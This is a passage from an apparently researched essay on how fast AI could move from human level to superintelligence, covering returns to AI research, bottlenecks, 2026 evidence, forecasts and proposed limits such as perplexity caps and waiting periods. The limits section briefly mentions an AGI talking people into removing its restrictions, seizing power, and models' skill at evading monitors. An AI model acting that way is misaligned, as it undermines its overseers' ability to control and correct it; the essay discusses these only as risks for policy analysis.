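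Most published estimates put r above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 1.25, from an earlier study of software such as chess programs and image recognition. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within their range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. If the first doubling takes six months, the simple model above gives 1.6 years when r is 1.9 but about four years when r is 1.2.

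These estimates are sensitive to the growth rates used. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. As for research effort, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency grows threefold and effort 3.3-fold, r is about 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If efficiency grows tenfold and effort 2.5-fold, r is about 2.5 and progress keeps accelerating.

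*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds the data inconclusive and argues that researchers would learn more from targeted experiments than from further analysis of past trends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, likewise calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for a value high enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

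### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth an intelligence explosion requires is implausible, partly because good ideas get harder to find. The usual example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

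This shows that research gets harder, but not that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of research effort, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That gives an r of around 5. If the chips themselves had done the research, their improvement would have increased research effort far more than 18-fold. Other fields may have much lower returns, and the history of chip-making can't settle the value of r for AI software. But a field with sharply diminishing returns can still support an explosion once its products do the research.

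Genewein and colleagues add that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work. Without reassigning computers, it could achieve the same increase in a little over a year through growth in hardware and software, which they estimate at about tenfold a year combined.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. In chess, for example, ratings rose by a few dozen points a year while computers became millions of times faster. However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo system, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

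The objection exposes a weakness in the model with r. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. Ten doublings would give a company about 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

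On the other hand, greater intelligence alone may not keep progress accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they let the same computers run more AI researchers. Without those gains, the number of researchers stays fixed unless computers are added, and in the paper's model a fixed number can't keep progress accelerating, however capable each researcher becomes.

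### What could hold the loop back

The human share of the work is one limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, total research capacity can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where L is the capacity of the human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks and nothing can make up for the rest, σ is 0 and capacity can grow at most tenfold, exactly as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. So the last few tasks that AI can't do may matter more than how fast it does the others.

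The supply of computers for experiments could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed about as much computing power as today's AI. But those researchers would have to share the computers on which they test their ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results, and TasteVal suggests that researchers with better judgement can get more out of the same computers.

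Faster thinking could also shorten each round of improvement. Ord describes a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of improving computers, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which means the speed would become infinite after four years.

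Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvement. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and could keep shortening them. Ord expects the time to reach some floor eventually. Even then, the passage from AGI to superintelligence could still be quick, because growth can be faster than exponential when each round takes a fixed time, and three-month rounds would allow eight improvements in two years.

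AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Feedback in biology is slower and less reliable.

Genewein and colleagues list two further bottlenecks that apply specifically to superhuman ability. The first is that developers need tests to tell which of two systems is better when both are beyond human level, and nobody has such tests for general intelligence. The second is that AI trained on human writing might be unable to form new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on writings from before Newton could have worked out general relativity. With that limit, each AI might stay near the human level, although a large group of them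 could still go further. An AI that could form new concepts would still need to test them against the world, at the speed of ordinary experiments.

AI progress could also speed up in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The resulting AI would be superhuman at AI research but not superintelligent, because it couldn't do other jobs such as running a hospital. They also expect temporary spurts. If two processes each use half of a company's computing and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other process.

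### The evidence of 2026

AI already does a good deal of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

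By Amdahl's law, if AI did 46% of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1.9 times as fast. At 23%, it would go 1.3 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check the AI's work and longer tasks are harder for AI. It could also be larger, because an agent that fails may still save someone time, and a company can try ideas that it would never have paid people to try.

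Model quality gives more direct evidence. In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown.

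The sevenfold faster fall in loss is what we would expect if AI were speeding up progress, and it happened during the same period that AI took over much of the coding at the leading companies. But the loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI's work, bigger budgets or people's ideas. Loss also doesn't measure general ability, so a sevenfold faster fall doesn't mean that AI will cross the human range seven times faster.

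Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research can already sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since AI coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising.

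That estimate leaves out the benefit of choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, assuming that the recent trend continues and applies to research at the leading companies. They found that the loop sustained itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. This result depends on AI doing all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

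### Forecasts of the gap

As a group, the experts whom Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 thought superintelligence was unlikely within two years of human-level AI, but likely within thirty. In a later survey, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth in the two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines would be well beyond AGI, so researchers who gave a low probability might expect an even longer gap between AGI and explosive growth.

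Models of automated research give higher probabilities. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes AI that matches the top human experts in every part of AI research. It estimates about a 60% chance that better software alone would then bring at least three years of progress, at the recent rate, within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would bring at least ten.

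*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an example in which six years of progress turn 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million more capable ones that think 120 times as fast. The number of AIs grows a thousandfold, while their thinking speed only quadruples. A reader of the paper objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. The criticism seems fair, because the paper's probabilities usefully summarize what the researchers believe but are only as reliable as the guesses behind them.

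The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI's research judgement improves. Under the assumptions its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, held in August 2026, the model's median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the assumption about research judgement with their own measurement, the median moved to late 2028 and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve as fast as those it does.

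Opinion has moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Todd reviewed past forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to take such dates seriously. However, those forecasts were mainly about test scores and company revenue. People who underestimated how soon AI would solve hard mathematics may not also be underestimating how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence.

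Ege Erdil expects a slower path. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Neither figure is a direct estimate of the gap, because AI could reach the level of a typical person years before full automation, and companies could take years to automate the last jobs after AI becomes able to do them.

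## Whether developers could hold AI at the human level

Most of these forecasts assume that companies will keep making AI more capable as fast as they can. Companies could instead stop when AI is about as capable as people, and the human-level stage would then last as long as they chose. Bostrom doubted in 1998 that they would stop, because each further step would bring large profits. Other writers have since suggested ways to hold AI at that level, and in late 2026 the leading companies began to propose their own limits.

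### Building in human weaknesses

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, suggest giving an AGI some of the limits that people have. Video game designers already do this on a small scale. A computer-controlled enemy could hit the player with every shot, so designers make it miss the first one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would do it for safety, starting with the hardware:

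- Working memory. The classic estimate is that people can hold about seven items in mind. The AGI's short-term memory would have room for only two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory.
- Storage. A brain could store up to about 10^15 bits if each synapse holds one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would allow the AGI far less, perhaps ten million bits. They think a thousand times that amount would already be unsafe, because the AGI could carry around a copy of Wikipedia.
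- Reaction time. People need about a tenth of a second to process a complex image, and they take longer to choose when there are more options. The AGI would have to pause for similar periods.
- Computing power. The AGI would perform no more operations a second than a brain does.

The storage limit of ten million bits would rule out today's AI. Even the small model on Taalas's chip has 8 billion weights, which at four bits each take up 32 billion bits, or 3,200 times the limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy restrictions. They take the limit from Turing, but he gave it as a practical capacity for the machines of his day, and thought that passing his test might take up to a billion bits.

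Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that an AI held to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence, meaning that it thinks better than people do. Suppose a mathematician and an AI each spend a year on a problem and get through the same number of steps. If the AI chooses better steps, it may find a proof that the mathematician would never have found. Limiting the number of operations an AI can perform has a similar weakness. Evolution may not have given the brain the most efficient methods, so a better-designed machine could do more with each operation. A company could also build a collective superintelligence out of a million machines that each run at human speed.

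For current language models, a speed limit might even be too strict. If a model could write no faster than people speak, it would produce little more than 3 tokens a second, at the usual 0.75 words per token. It would need about three and a half days to solve a problem that required a million tokens of reasoning, even if a person could solve it in an hour. The same limit could therefore leave a model far below people on one task and far above them on another.

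Trazzi and Yampolskiy would add limits in software. The AGI couldn't rewrite its own code, and it would have human biases, such as underestimating how long a plan will take. These biases might spoil any attempt to seize power, but they might also spoil useful work, such as building a hospital. They argue that the AGI couldn't talk people into removing the limits, since it would be no smarter than a person. That isn't very reassuring, because people of ordinary ability often persuade each other to break rules.

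A full set of human limits would also be very hard to write down. It would have to specify which questions a person can answer, how long each answer takes and which mistakes are likely. Someone who could specify all that would have almost everything needed to build a machine that passes the Turing test. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conclude that specifying the limits is at least as hard as building such a machine.

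### Leaving out autonomy or breadth

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, avoids this problem by not aiming at the human level. He objects that "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, or how independently a system acts; generality, or how many kinds of task it can handle; and intelligence, or how well it does them. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people, a stricter standard than the one used here.

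Aguirre thinks the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy makes people so effective and would let machines replace them completely. He would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a brilliant program that only designs drugs, or a clever general assistant whose work a person supervises. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to bring most of the benefits people want from AGI.

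To enforce this, governments would cap the computing power used to train AI and to run it, and the cap on running it would also limit how fast it works. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies and require security features in the chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Aguirre doesn't want the ban to be permanent. People could decide to build more powerful systems once they knew how to do so safely.

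This approach suits AI's uneven abilities much better than a list of human limits, because an AI could be superhuman at chemistry without breaking any rule. But autonomy is easy to add. With the right software, anyone can have a general assistant work alone for days without changing the model.

A fixed cap on computing also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same cap allows the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI at the same level. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer.

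### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even an AI with exactly the right goals might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each one. Altman and Brockman therefore accept that AI will pass the human level, but want to control how far above it AI gets at any time. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

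They propose perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November.

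In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only draw out intelligence that a model gained by learning to predict text. If so, a fall in a model's prediction loss should be a sign of new abilities before anyone knows what they are. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss levels at which new abilities have appeared so far.

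| Pretraining loss | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Benefit from reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative work in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed level until they can monitor AI well enough, for example with a good method to replace reading its written reasoning. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

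He also lists weaknesses in the measure, and Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces his list. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in intelligence, so a limit set slightly too low could allow far more ability than intended.

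Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. The figures Kaplan gives for OpenAI's older models, as reported by IT之家, show how much this omission matters. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

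| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable. They might also do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

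The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pachocki himself says that perplexity misses the gains from written reasoning and wants other measurements too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

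Neither the loss nor Anthropic's capability score shows where the human level is. In the earlier example of ten abilities, a rule that none may exceed the human level would have stopped progress in year 2.5, when the slowest ability was only a quarter of the way to that level. Real AI has already passed the point where its first ability reaches the human level, so such a rule would require making existing models worse at mathematics.

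OpenAI's answer is to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the AI, so no one has to define the human level. This seems workable, but it could stop AI well below the human level in some abilities and well above it in others.

### Waiting before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, but he wants to slow it down. He proposes a law to keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement. After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next model. A government agency could extend the wait.

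Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted this, and that the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic delaying a training run by six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

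Delaying the use of each new AI model in research has more effect, because the delay repeats with every model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence.

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
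|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing in line with the last column, a wait of about six months would produce a delay of one year. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and all the figures depend on a single model, but it suggests that the wait Amodei proposed is too short to gain the year or two he wants.

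### Keeping to a limit

Competition makes any limit hard to keep. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI made a real sacrifice when it paused the training of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards. A company may also speed up while calling for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a METR study that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

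Promises are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The article still accepts that the delay is probably real, because the company had already mentioned one in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

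Amodei thinks the rules should be law for every leading company, and that outside evaluators should have nearly the same access as employees. To deal with China, he would use America's lead and restrict chip exports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about China but worries that companies could game the risk reports Amodei wants to require. He also says evaluators aren't getting the full access they were promised.

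Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. A human-level stage lasting many years would probably need such an agreement, since a lead of six to twelve months is too short to allow a ten-year pause.

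Some people oppose any such limits. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit the company. Albergotti says Sacks saw little reason to hold AI back because it was improving gradually in a competitive market, with people still supervising most of its work. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. The acceleration METR measured has also made the idea that progress is gradual less convincing than it was in 2025.

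Sincere people can still write rules that favour their own companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who says that Amodei writes pages about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else.

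This objection is weaker against a waiting period, which would mostly hold back the leading developer and give smaller rivals time to catch up. It applies more to Amodei's proposal to let the government block the training of dangerous models, because officials would have to judge each case. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway, but would rather leave them to the government than to companies that profit from going ahead.
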